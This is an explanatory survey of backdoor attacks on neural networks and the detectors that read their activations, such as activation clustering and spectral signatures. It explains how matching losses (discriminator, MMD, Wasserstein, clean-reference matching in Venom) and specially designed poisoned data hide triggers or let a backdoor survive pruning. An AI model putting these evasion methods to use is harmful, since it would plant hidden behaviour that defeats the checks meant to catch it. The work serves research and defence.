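# Backdoors trained to match a clean model's activations or attention, and what this hides from detectors

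## What is a backdoor, and how do detectors read a network's activations?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a small pattern in an image, a phrase in a text or any other condition the attacker chose in advance. On benign inputs, which lack the trigger, the model works as users expect, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations in deep neural networks to 2017. In one experiment from that year, researchers put a sticker on images of stop signs, labelled the images as speed limits and added them to the training data for a street-sign classifier. The trained network classified ordinary stop signs correctly but classified those with the sticker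 as speed limits.

Outputs on benign inputs don't reveal the backdoor, so many defences examine the network's internal activity, which often looks unusual when a trigger is present. Some attackers have responded with a matching loss, an extra training term that penalises differences between two sets of internal values, so that triggered inputs produce internal activity similar to that of benign ones. "Hiding" a backdoor can mean that it survives an attempt to erase it, that it escapes a particular detector, or that it leaves no internal difference for any detector to find. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

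### How poisoned samples teach a trigger

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes them step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs lie from the correct labels. An attacker who can add samples to the training data needs no other access. The attacker takes images from various classes, stamps the trigger on them, and gives them the label of the target class, the label that every triggered input should later receive. These are the poisoned samples. Training on the mixture then minimises a sum of two terms:

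total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over benign samples + Σ L(f(x̃), t) over poisoned samples

Here f is the network, L is the penalty for a wrong output, x is a benign image with true label y, x̃ is an image with the trigger, and t is the target class. The poisoned images differ in content but share the trigger and the label t, so training can easily reduce the second sum by linking the two.

The link between trigger and target class can become nearly independent of the rest of the image. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a traffic-sign classifier with 200 poisoned images, 0.5% of the data, all from a single class. The trigger then sent 99.6% of images from that class to the target class. It also sent 54.6% of images across all classes there, although the network had never seen the trigger on most of those classes. When the researchers pasted the trigger onto random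 images that belonged to no class, 98.7% went to the target class.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Benign accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, a September 2026 preprint on healthcare imaging, measured both on chest radiographs and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a bright 3-by-3-pixel square near the bottom right corner, and the target was class 0, which in CIFAR-10 means airplanes. The attack succeeds, for example, when the model labels a truck photograph with the square as an airplane. The attack success rate excludes airplane photographs because they would get that label anyway.

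With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate averaged 91.7% over five training runs, and benign accuracy was 76.8%. Networks trained on clean data reached 77.9% benign accuracy and misclassified 3.9% of triggered images as class 0. A user who checked only benign accuracy would have seen a drop of about one percentage point.

### Three things a defender can inspect

Guo and colleagues sort defences by the object under inspection: an input, a model or a training set.

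Detectors of triggered inputs work at run time, while the model is in use. A common example is STRIP, which blends the incoming image with other images and measures the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. As *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) explains, the entropy tends to be lower for a triggered image because the trigger can still force the target label after blending.

Backdoored-model detection classifies a whole network as clean or backdoored. For each class, Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network classify images from all other classes as that class. If the pattern for one class is far smaller than the rest, the defender suspects a backdoor that targets that class.

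Poisoned-data detection classifies each training sample as clean or poisoned, and it requires access to the training set. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, do this. They were designed for an attacker who supplies data but does not control training. An attacker who adds a matching loss must control training, and the victim then usually receives a finished model and never sees the poisoned samples.

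Researchers can still run the same calculations on a finished model if they mix benign and triggered inputs themselves. *Marksman Backdoor* did so with 5,000 benign and 500 triggered samples per dataset. This shows whether the two kinds of input differ in the way the detector measures. It does not show that a victim could have run the detector, because the victim would first have needed triggered inputs. Detection also differs from a removal defence, which tries to erase a backdoor by retraining or pruning, whether or not anyone has found one.

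### What the activations contain

A deep network processes an input in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the previous layer and computes new ones. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images in this literature, a layer consists of channels. Each channel applies one small filter at every position of the image and produces a map of values, high where the filter's pattern is present and low elsewhere. An activation is the value, or the map of values, that a neuron or channel produces for one input. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to features that matter for the classification. The final layer turns the last set of activations into a score for each class. (Transformers add a further set of internal values, the attention weights between parts of the input.)

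A detector therefore treats each image as a long list of numbers, or equivalently as a point in a space with many dimensions. In Tamang's network, the inspected layer had 128 channels and produced about 8,000 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue that triggered images form their own group in that space because they reach the target label for different reasons than benign images do. A real speed-limit sign activates features of speed-limit signs, while a stop sign with the sticker activates features of both stop signs and the sticker, which only the network's last steps turn into "speed limit". Tang and colleagues put more weight on the trigger. In their traffic-sign network, triggered images from two different classes partly overlapped but lay apart from the benign images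 of the target class. The two accounts differ on whether the triggered group should lie near its original class or in a region that the trigger determines, but both predict a gap between that group and the benign images of the target class.

The gap between poisoned and clean samples appears in the activations but is hard to find in the pixels. Chen and colleagues tested their clustering on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. It sorted 58.6% of samples correctly using the raw images and 99.97% using activations from the last hidden layer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, likewise found no usable signal in the pixels of CIFAR-10. They argue that training amplifies whatever helps to predict the label, and in a poisoned class the trigger predicts it very well.

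Defences that read activations rely on two assumptions: that triggered inputs produce different activation values from benign inputs of the target class, and that they use extra neurons, which benign inputs leave mostly idle. A pruning defence that Chen and colleagues describe relies on the second assumption and deletes neurons that stay dormant on clean data. Artificial Brain Stimulation, which Guo and colleagues include in their survey, also relies on it. This method stimulates single neurons and looks for any that raise the score of one class regardless of the input. Extra neurons are the opposite of those in the decision path, which *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) defines as the set of neurons crucial for classifying benign samples of the target class in a clean model.

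Pruning relies on a stronger assumption than clustering does. If a neuron is active for triggered inputs and silent for benign ones, its activation values differ between the two. But activation values can also differ when both kinds of input activate the same neurons. An attack that leaves no extra neurons to prune may therefore still leave a difference that clustering can detect.

### Activation clustering

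Chen and colleagues first train the network on the suspect data. They then run every training sample through it, record the last hidden layer's activations, and group them by class.

Within each class, they compress the records to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which re-expresses the data as a few independent sources of variation. They do this because near and far points become harder to tell apart by distance as the number of dimensions grows. The k-means algorithm then divides the compressed records into two clusters. It assigns each record to the nearer of two centres, moves the centres, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Any poisoned samples in the class should end up together, usually in the smaller cluster.

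What remains is to decide whether the smaller cluster is poisoned at all. Tamang stresses that k-means with two clusters always returns a split, even in a class with no poisoned samples. Chen and colleagues proposed three ways to judge the result:

- Compare sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while in a poisoned class the smaller cluster held about the poisoned share. The most uneven clean classes split 70 to 30.
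- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones more, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
- Retrain the network without the suspect cluster and let it classify the removed samples. Benign samples mostly return to their given label, and poisoned samples mostly go to the class they came from. This was the most reliable test and also the most expensive.

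In 2018 tests, the method separated nearly all poisoned samples in the digit data and every one in the traffic-sign data. It did equally well on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature, "travelerthehorse", at the end of positive reviews labelled as negative. It also worked on classes that contained several kinds of object, where k-means might have grouped samples by kind of object instead of separating the poisoned ones from the clean ones.

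Tamang's results are more mixed. That implementation used a related compression method and flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of the class. It found more than 99% of poisoned chest radiographs at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, it found 91.6% of poisoned images when 1% of the data was poisoned and 96.0% when 5% was poisoned. It found none when 10% was poisoned, although the backdoor worked in 97.2% of attempts.

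The size limit probably explains the collapse. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so adding that many poisoned images to the target class makes it half poisoned, and neither half is small enough to look suspicious. Tamang did not check whether the suppressed clusters would have separated the two groups. The method also raised false alarms, flagging 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data.

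### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues dispense with clusters and give every sample a score. They too train on the suspect data and handle each class separately. First they centre the activations by subtracting the class average from each sample's list of numbers. Then they stack the centred lists into a table and compute its top right singular vector, which is the direction in which the samples of the class vary most. Each sample's score is the square of its projection on that direction:

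score of sample i = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

R(xᵢ) is the sample's activations, R̄ is the class average and v is the singular vector. If the poisoned samples lie far from the benign ones, the activations vary most along the line between the two groups, so v points roughly along that line and the poisoned samples score high. The defender estimates the largest number of samples that could be poisoned, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the network from scratch.

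On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added poisoned images amounting to 5% or 10% of the target class. In their main experiments, the attack success rate was between 74.2% and 99.9% before filtering. After they removed the images their filter flagged and retrained the network, the highest rate was 8.3%, in a case where a network trained on clean data already misclassified 8.0% of the same images. In one run the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate still fell to 2.0%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code.

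A one-dimensional example shows how the score works. Suppose a class has ten samples and the network produces a single number for each, 0 for the nine benign samples and 10 for the poisoned one. The mean is 1. There is only one direction to project on, so the score is the squared distance from the mean. Each benign sample scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and the poisoned sample scores (10 − 1)² = 81, so removing the highest-scoring sample removes the poisoned one.

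Now suppose the poisoned sample moves to 1 and the benign samples vary, as real ones would, with three at −1, three at 0 and three at 1. The mean is 0.1. The samples at −1 score 1.21, those at 0 score 0.01, and those at 1, including the poisoned one, score 0.81. Removing the highest score now discards a benign sample and keeps the poisoned one. The poisoned sample still has the same label and trigger, but it is closer to the benign group relative to the spread within that group.

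Tran and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, less than one half, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. If the squared distance between the two group means is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the projection misclassifies less than a share ε of each group. With ε = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the means must be at least √60 ≈ 7.7 apart. A poisoned sample at 10 meets this condition, but one at 1 falls far short. The proof uses the number 6 for convenience, and detection can succeed below the bound.

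Real images can behave like the second half of the example. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) ran the detector on 800 images of a target class, 100 of them poisoned, with a threshold that should have selected 135 suspects. For most of the class pairs tested, the detector selected none of the poisoned images, which the paper attributes to the small separation between poisoned and benign data.

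The gap between poisoned and benign samples may also lie in a direction that the detector does not examine. If benign samples vary strongly in other ways, such as background or pose, the top singular vector captures that variation and misses the poisoned group. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this happened often. With a one-pixel trigger and 5,000 benign images in the target class, filtering by the top singular vector worked with about 512 or more poisoned images but failed with 64 to 256. In that range, the filter removed benign images instead, and the backdoor became more reliable than with no defence.

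Spectral scores can also fail when too many samples are poisoned. In Tamang's CIFAR-10 experiment with a half-poisoned target class, they ranked a random poisoned image above a random benign one only 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Tamang doesn't explain this, but it may follow from the formula. When the two groups are the same size, they are equally far from the mean, however wide the gap between them. For example, with five samples at 0 and five at 10, the mean is 5 and every sample scores 25.

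Two later detectors use more of the activations' statistical structure. One of them, SPECTRE, estimates the mean and covariance of the benign samples' activations with methods that tolerate poisoned samples in the data. It then rescales all the activations so that the benign ones vary about equally in every direction, which makes the poisoned group stand out more. SPECTRE chooses which samples to remove using an outlier score that combines several directions.

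SCAn, a detector by Tang and colleagues, treats each activation list as the sum of a class identity and a variation, such as lighting or pose. It assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class, and estimates that distribution from a small clean dataset. It then tests whether one identity or a mixture of two better fits the samples in each class. This can expose a poisoned class in which simple clustering finds no clear division.

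## How did earlier attacks make triggered and benign inputs look alike inside a network?

The original tests of activation clustering and spectral signatures used backdoors that were not built to evade these detectors. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) considered a defence-aware attacker, who knows the detector and trains the network to evade it. This attacker keeps the ordinary backdoor training and adds a loss that penalises differences between the activations of triggered and benign inputs. Both sets of activations come from the network being trained, so the attacker needs no clean reference model. Most later attacks share this design and vary mainly in how they measure the difference between activations.

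### Training against a discriminator

Tan and Shokri split the classifier f into two parts. The layers up to a chosen hidden layer, H, turn an input x into activations H(x), and the remaining layers turn those activations into class scores. A small separate network, the discriminator D, receives only H(x) and classifies the input as triggered or benign. The two networks have opposed objectives:

discriminator: minimise L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

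classifier: minimise L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

L is the usual classification loss, with the target class as the label y whenever x carries the trigger. L_D is the discriminator's loss, B(x) is 1 for a triggered input and 0 for a benign one, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's loss falls when the discriminator's loss rises. Training the classifier therefore moves the activations of triggered inputs to where the discriminator classifies them as benign. The discriminator then trains on the new activations and learns any remaining difference, which further training of the classifier reduces.

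If this training worked perfectly, activations from triggered and benign inputs would have the same distribution, and no discriminator could do better than chance. A discriminator that stops improving is weaker evidence of a match, because it shows only that training has found no further difference that one small network can use in one layer's activations.

Tan and Shokri tested two common image architectures, DenseNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 and a German dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes. The trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square added to 5% of the training images. They ran each detector on a network with an ordinary backdoor and on one trained with the matching loss, removed the images it flagged, and retrained. In the table, the figure before the arrow is for the ordinary backdoor and the figure after it is for the backdoor with the matching loss. The clustering score is the adjusted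 Rand index, which is 1 when the two clusters separate poisoned from benign images perfectly and about 0 when they do no better than a random split.

| Network and data | Poisoned images left by spectral signatures | Attack success after that filter | Clustering score | Attack success after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% → 63.0% | 1.1% → 97.3% | 0.979 → 0.182 | 1.7% → 76.4% |
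| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1.5% → 68.5% | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.997 → 0.271 | 0.0% → 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% → 46.9% | 1.5% → 97.3% | 0.998 → 0.001 | 1.9% → 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.6% → 54.4% | 0.3% → 90.3% | 0.997 → 0.642 | 1.1% → 74.3% |

The spectral filter did about as well as chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on the traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 it discarded 46.5% of the target class, so discarding images at random would have left 53.5% of the poisoned ones. On the traffic signs it discarded 69% of the class, so random discarding would have left 31% of the poisoned images. The filter left more than half of them, which means it mostly discarded benign images.

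The clustering results are less uniform. For VGG on traffic signs, the score of 0.642 is far above zero, so the clusters still separated many poisoned images from benign ones. Yet the backdoor returned in 74.3% of attempts after retraining, even though Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender would always discard the right cluster. A few leftover poisoned images can be enough. Tan and Shokri cite earlier work in which about 50 produced an attack success rate above 90%. A high success rate after filtering is therefore poor evidence that the activations match.

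In these tests, the defender has the poisoned training set but computes the activations with the attacker's network. A defender with that data could instead train a new network on it without a discriminator. Tan and Shokri made their ordinary backdoors this way, and both detectors worked well on those. The matching loss protects the attacker when the victim has to rely on the attacker's network.

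Tan and Shokri also tested a removal defence that prunes the neurons whose average activation differs most between benign and triggered inputs. With VGG on CIFAR-10, pruning eventually erased the matched backdoor, but by then benign accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. They also built a narrower loss to counter this defence, shrinking only the activations of the neurons that pruning would otherwise select. With this loss, on DenseNet with traffic signs, pruning removed useful neurons first, and the attack success rate rose while benign accuracy collapsed. Tan and Shokri left out the other two combinations of network and data because pruning had already failed there against the ordinary backdoor.

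### Comparing distributions directly

An attacker can also compute a distance between the benign and triggered activations directly, without a second network. A loss that compares only the means of the two groups misses other differences between them. Suppose that one neuron outputs −1 for half of the benign inputs, 1 for the other half, and 0 for every triggered input. Both groups have a mean of 0, so this neuron adds nothing to the loss, yet a detector that flagged values near 0 would catch every triggered input. Matching the means also doesn't constrain correlations between neurons. Two neurons could rise and fall together on benign inputs and move in opposite directions on triggered ones, even if each neuron had the same mean in both groups.

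Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, use a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which is built from the similarity of individual pairs:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are activations from triggered inputs, b and b′ are activations from benign inputs, and k is a similarity function, or kernel. The formula adds the average similarities within the two groups and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel.

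A Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), gives 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For the single neuron above, with σ = 1, the average similarity is 1 between triggered inputs, 0.57 between benign inputs and 0.61 between triggered and benign inputs. MMD² is then 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, so the loss is positive even though the two groups have the same mean. With a linear kernel, which multiplies the two activations, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the means and gives 0.

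Xia and colleagues tried both linear and Gaussian kernels. The Gaussian kernels hid the backdoor better, but even the linear one greatly weakened the three activation-based detectors they tested. Those detectors evidently depend heavily on the gap between the mean activations of triggered and benign inputs. The mathematical guarantee for spectral signatures also requires that gap.

Their full training objective is

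total loss = benign loss + backdoor loss + λ · average of MMD² over the chosen layers

and it compares triggered images only with benign images of the target class, the group among which a detector would look for them. The average over layers came out of a measurement. Xia and colleagues trained ordinary backdoored networks with four kinds of trigger and four architectures, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces, and measured the gap at three depths with MMD and two other distances. In about 70% of the combinations, all three distances placed the triggered images farther from the benign images of the target class than the nearest other class was.

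A loss on the last hidden layer alone makes triggered and benign inputs look alike at that layer, but they remain distinguishable at earlier ones. Xia and colleagues scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged inputs that carry the trigger with the share of triggered inputs that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On CIFAR-10 networks matched only at the last layer, activation clustering scored 0.962 at an earlier layer and spectral signatures scored 0.985. Subspace reconstruction, which learns the usual pattern of activations from about 200 benign images and flags inputs that fit it badly, scored 0.867. Xia and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks, including Tan and Shokri's, fall short because they constrain a single layer. Their evidence is indirect, because they restricted their own MMD loss to one layer and did not rerun Tan and Shokri's discriminator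 attack.

Matching at all three depths defeated the detectors at each depth. On an even mixture of triggered and benign CIFAR-10 images, the scores for activation clustering fell from 0.979–0.997 to 0.546–0.645, below the 0.667 that a detector would score by flagging every image. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, the matching loss lowered average benign accuracy only from 90.7% to 90.2% and the average attack success rate only from 99.3% to 99.2%.

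Some internal difference between triggered and benign images remained after matching. The triggered images were closer to the benign images of the target class than any other class was, but in nearly every comparison they were still farther from those benign images than two samples of the benign images were from each other. The three detectors could not use this difference. Neural Cleanse does not rely on it, because it works backwards from the network's outputs to a small trigger. It still recovered patch triggers from the matched networks, although it worked less well on the face data than on CIFAR-10.

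### The Wasserstein distance

Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, measure the gap by how far one group of activations would have to move to become the other. For a single neuron the calculation is easy. Sort both groups, pair the smallest value with the smallest and so on upwards, and average the squared differences:

W(A, B)² = ∫₀¹ (F_A⁻¹(z) − F_B⁻¹(z))² dz

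F_A⁻¹(z) is the value below which a share z of group A lies. In the earlier example, the sorted benign values of −1, −1, 1 and 1 are paired with four zeros. Each pair differs by 1, so the distance is 1 even though both groups have a mean of 0.

Activations with hundreds of dimensions have no such order. The usual remedy, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both groups onto a line, computes the one-dimensional distance there, and averages the squares over L different lines:

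SW(A, B)² = (1/L) · Σ W(θₗ · A, θₗ · B)²

where θₗ is the direction of line l. Random lines often miss the directions in which the groups differ, so a reliable estimate may take thousands of them. Doan and colleagues instead use one line per class, given by the weights from which the final layer computes that class's score.

Comparing activations only along one line per class takes little compute and concentrates on directions that affect the output, but it misses differences in other directions. The CIFAR-10 network used by Doan and colleagues has ten classes and a hidden layer of 512 dimensions. If the trigger shifted activations at right angles to all ten lines, the loss would be zero, but a detector that reads all 512 dimensions could still find the shift. Doan and colleagues state a theorem that their measure is a valid distance between distributions in this space. Judging by the formula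 alone, the theorem can hold only under assumptions that rule out such shifts, because otherwise two different distributions could be at distance zero.

Like Xia and colleagues, Tan and Shokri fix the trigger and reshape the classifier around it. Doan and colleagues learn the trigger as well, using a generator network that adds faint noise to each image, under a cap that keeps the change invisible. The generator's objective includes the Wasserstein term, so training searches for noise that yields the target label while keeping activations close to benign ones. The classifier and the generator first train in alternation. Doan and colleagues then freeze the generator and continue training the classifier alone, whose objective contains no matching term.

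Wasserstein Backdoor reportedly resisted several representative defences on four image datasets. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) describes it as a way to hide from detectors such as activation clustering.

In *DEFEAT*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022) compare single images instead of groups, and a clean network plays a part in the comparison. They first train a small classifier on the activations of each chosen layer of a clean network. They then fine-tune that network to carry the backdoor while the small classifiers stay fixed. For each image x and its triggered version T(x), the loss is the weighted sum, over layers, of

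|hₗ(zₗ(x)) − hₗ(zₗ(T(x)))|

where zₗ is the layer's activations and hₗ the class scores that the small classifier computes from them. A triggered photograph of a truck should thus look like the same truck to the layers in question, even though the network finally labels it as the target class. Differences that leave the class scores unchanged go unpenalised. The clean network supplies the starting weights and the measuring instrument, but both sets of activations still come from the network that carries the backdoor.

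The published tests of DEFEAT mostly measure how well the backdoor survives defences, rather than how well it hides in the network's activations. The backdoor escaped STRIP and Neural Cleanse, which rely on the network's outputs. It also kept an attack success rate above 90% when pruning had removed 95% of the neurons in VGG's last convolutional layer and cut benign accuracy to about 60%. Fine-tuning on clean data under the guidance of a second network lowered the attack success rate from 99.0% to 80.0% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, compared with a drop from 94.3% to 7.5% for an ordinary patch backdoor. Zhao and colleagues did not test activation clustering or spectral signatures, the detectors that an activation-matching loss would most directly affect.

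### Hiding the difference through the training data

An attacker who only supplies data cannot add a matching loss to the victim's objective. Xia and colleagues tried to get the same effect through the trigger and found it hard. They optimised a trigger on a clean network so that it changed the label but kept the activations close to benign ones. However, a new network trained on images with this trigger learned an easier and less concealed way to recognise them. Tang and colleagues had earlier reduced the separation between triggered and benign inputs with a trigger that works only on images from certain classes, but a visible gap remained when the victim used standard data augmentation, such as cropping and flipping the training images.

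Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) made that last observation in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, where they designed poisoned data to prevent the separation. They suggest two reasons why the separation normally appears. The network may learn to respond to the trigger so strongly that this response overrides everything else in the image. It may also learn the trigger as a shortcut, separate from the features it uses for ordinary classification.

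Their method works against both tendencies by labelling some triggered images correctly. Suppose the target class is airplanes and two photographs of trucks carry the trigger, one labelled as an airplane and the other as a truck. A network that classified every triggered image as an airplane would get the second photograph wrong. To fit both labels, it has to combine the trigger with other features of each image, and Qi and colleagues expect this to mix the trigger's signal with the signals from benign images.

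The correct labels also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses a weakened trigger in training and the full trigger in the attack, where its stronger signal outweighs what the network learned from the correctly labelled examples. Different training images also carry different parts of the trigger, so their activations scatter instead of forming one cluster. Qi and colleagues built two attacks this way. Adap-Blend's trigger is a faint picture mixed into the whole image, and each poisoned sample gets only some pieces of it. Adap-Patch uses small patches instead.

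They report that these attacks bypassed the existing detectors that rely on separation. The attacks challenge activation clustering and spectral signatures more directly than the discriminator attack does, because the victim trains the network from scratch on the poisoned data, which is the situation those detectors were designed for. By 2025 new defences were taking this weakness as their premise, including *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025), which observes that recent strong attacks easily break the assumption that triggered and benign inputs are separable inside the network.

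Making a trigger invisible in the image does not by itself make triggered and benign inputs look alike inside the network. In July 2025, *3S-Attack*, by Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, built a trigger from features that a network would use for the target class anyway. The attack first trains a preliminary clean network and uses a saliency map to find the regions of a target-class image that matter most for its classification. From these regions it selects spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that make up the picture. It then shifts the same frequencies in other images towards their values in the target-class image, and caps the change to any single pixel. It uses no activation-matching loss and leaves the training of the backdoored network to the victim.

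Across five datasets, the attack success rate ranged from 89.3% to 97.4%. STRIP could not separate triggered from benign images, and a detector for unusual frequencies flagged fewer than 2% of the triggered ones. Pruning reduced benign accuracy sooner than it reduced the attack success rate. However, when Yin and colleagues tried activation clustering on two of the datasets, traffic signs and animal photographs, the target class had a higher silhouette score than any benign class on both. Neural Cleanse identified the target class on the traffic signs but not on the animals.

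Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the 3S attack is not fully hidden in the network's features. They suggest that the victim's network still assigned some neurons to the trigger, which the attacker could not prevent without access to training. They also say that evading activation clustering is extremely challenging without that access, which seems to conflict with the earlier results for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. The labels may explain the difference. Every poisoned image in the 3S attack carries the target label, so nothing in the data penalises a network for learning the trigger as a separate shortcut.

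## How does a loss match a backdoored network to a clean one?

Most of the attacks described so far compare triggered and benign inputs inside the backdoored network. An attacker can instead train a second network on clean data only and compare against its activations. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* introduced Venom, which uses such a clean reference model, in 2024. Venom adds a second training task to an existing attack, which keeps its own trigger, poisoned samples and any extra loss.

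Tan and Shokri, like Xia and colleagues, mainly wanted to escape detectors, whereas Venom is meant to keep a backdoor working after a removal defence. In the Venom paper, a backdoor survives if triggered inputs still receive the target label after the defence, or if the defence lowers benign accuracy so much that nobody would want the repaired model. The second outcome explains much of Venom's design, which makes the backdoor and the ordinary classifier depend on the same neurons. Venom relies on the attack it builds on to resist activation clustering and similar detectors.

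### Who could use Venom?

Venom requires control over training, and the paper describes two kinds of attacker who have it. The first is a training service, or someone who has broken into it. A customer sends the service a clean dataset, a network architecture and a training schedule, and gets back a trained model. The attacker can poison the data and change how training runs, but cannot alter the architecture because the customer would notice. The second uploads a model to a public repository such as Hugging Face and controls everything about it.

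In both cases the defender can only modify the finished model, for instance by fine-tuning or pruning it. A customer of a training service at least has the clean dataset to use for this.

An attacker who can only supply data cannot use Venom. The paper leaves open how to design poisoned samples that will have activations like those of benign samples after a victim's ordinary training. The correctly labelled triggered images of Qi and colleagues go some way towards this, but they were designed to evade detectors that look for separate clusters, not to help a backdoor survive removal.

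### Attention transfer

Venom adapts its loss from a technique for training a small convolutional network, the student, to learn from a larger trained network, the teacher. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) trained the student to give correct labels and to respond strongly at the same places in an image as the teacher.

A layer produces one activation map per channel. Zagoruyko and Komodakis combine these into a single attention map by squaring the activations and adding them up across channels at each position. (This is unrelated to the attention weights in a transformer.) For example, two channels with activations (3, 0, 0, 1) and (−4, 0, 2, 1) at four positions give the attention map (25, 0, 4, 2). They assume that a neuron with a large activation, positive or negative, is important for the image. In a network trained to recognise faces, the maps from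 the middle layers had high values around the eyes, nose and lips, while those from the top layers covered the whole face.

The student's training objective is

total loss = classification loss + (β/2) · Σ ‖ Q_S/‖Q_S‖ − Q_T/‖Q_T‖ ‖

where the sum runs over the chosen layers. Q_S and Q_T are the student's and the teacher's attention maps for the same image, written as lists of numbers. ‖Q‖ is the length of such a list, the square root of the sum of its squares, and β sets the weight of the term. Dividing each map by its length removes its overall strength, so the loss compares only how the activity is distributed over the image. Zagoruyko and Komodakis stress that the student's training depends on this step.

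On CIFAR-10, attention transfer reduced the error of one small student from 8.77% to 7.93%. Copying the teacher's full activations instead reduced it only to 8.51%. Defenders have also used attention transfer. In neural attention distillation, as *BackWeak* (2025) describes it, they fine-tune a backdoored network on a little clean data and then use the result as the teacher.

### Same-input and cross-input matching

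In attention transfer, both networks receive the same image. An attacker with a clean reference model can do this too, or can compare two different images. Let a(x) be the activations of the backdoored network for an input x, and c(x) those of the clean reference model:

same-input matching: make a(x) close to c(x)

cross-input matching: make a(x̃) close to c(r)

Here x̃ is a triggered image and r is a benign image of the target class. Suppose again that the target class is airplanes and x̃ is a photograph of a truck with the trigger. Same-input matching would give the triggered truck the activations it has in the clean model, which classifies it as a truck, whereas cross-input matching gives it the activations an airplane has in the clean model.

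Same-input matching therefore suits benign images, where the attacker wants normal behaviour, but works against the backdoor on triggered ones. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) applies it only to benign samples. In this scenario, an authority poses as a customer to test a model provider who knows about the defence and tries to pass. The provider trains a clean model, copies its weights, and trains the copy on a dataset that includes poisoned samples. An extra loss term keeps the copy's class scores on benign samples close to those of the clean model.

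Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, also started from clean networks and added losses that kept the backdoored networks similar to clean ones, to hinder detectors that classify a whole network without access to triggered inputs. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. Three established detectors scored between 62.9% and 73.7%. The best entry in the competition scored 99.98%, although entrants could train their detectors on labelled examples of such networks. The similarity losses weakened the established detectors but did not make the backdoored networks indistinguishable from clean ones.

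*BadEncoder* (2021) uses both kinds of matching at once. It attacks an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features from which other people train their own classifiers. The attacker collects at least one reference image of the target class, such as a photograph of a stop sign from the internet. Training then combines three terms:

- The backdoored encoder should give triggered images features similar to those it gives the reference image. This is cross-input matching within one network, and it creates the backdoor.
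- The backdoored encoder should give the reference image features similar to those that the clean encoder gives it. Otherwise, a later classifier might not recognise the reference image as a stop sign, and triggered images would share its wrong label.
- The two encoders should give similar features to other benign images, which preserves benign accuracy.

In one test, a traffic-sign classifier built on the backdoored encoder assigned 98.64% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 2.79% for one built on the clean encoder. Together, the first two loss terms move the features of a triggered image towards those of a target-class image in the clean encoder. Venom compares these two sets of features directly, using activations inside a classifier instead of an encoder's output.

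### Choosing the decision path

Venom also differs from attention transfer in that it compares individual neurons. In a convolutional network, a neuron here means a channel, whose activation is a whole map. A collapsed attention map does not show which channel was active. In the two-channel example above, swapping the channels' activations leaves the attention map at (25, 0, 4, 2). A backdoored network could therefore match a clean attention map perfectly while using different channels, which a defender could still prune.

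Venom compares the neurons on the decision path, which it takes from the clean model. This "path" is a small set of neurons in one late layer, not a route through the whole network. The paper found no neurons in the early layers that met its criteria.

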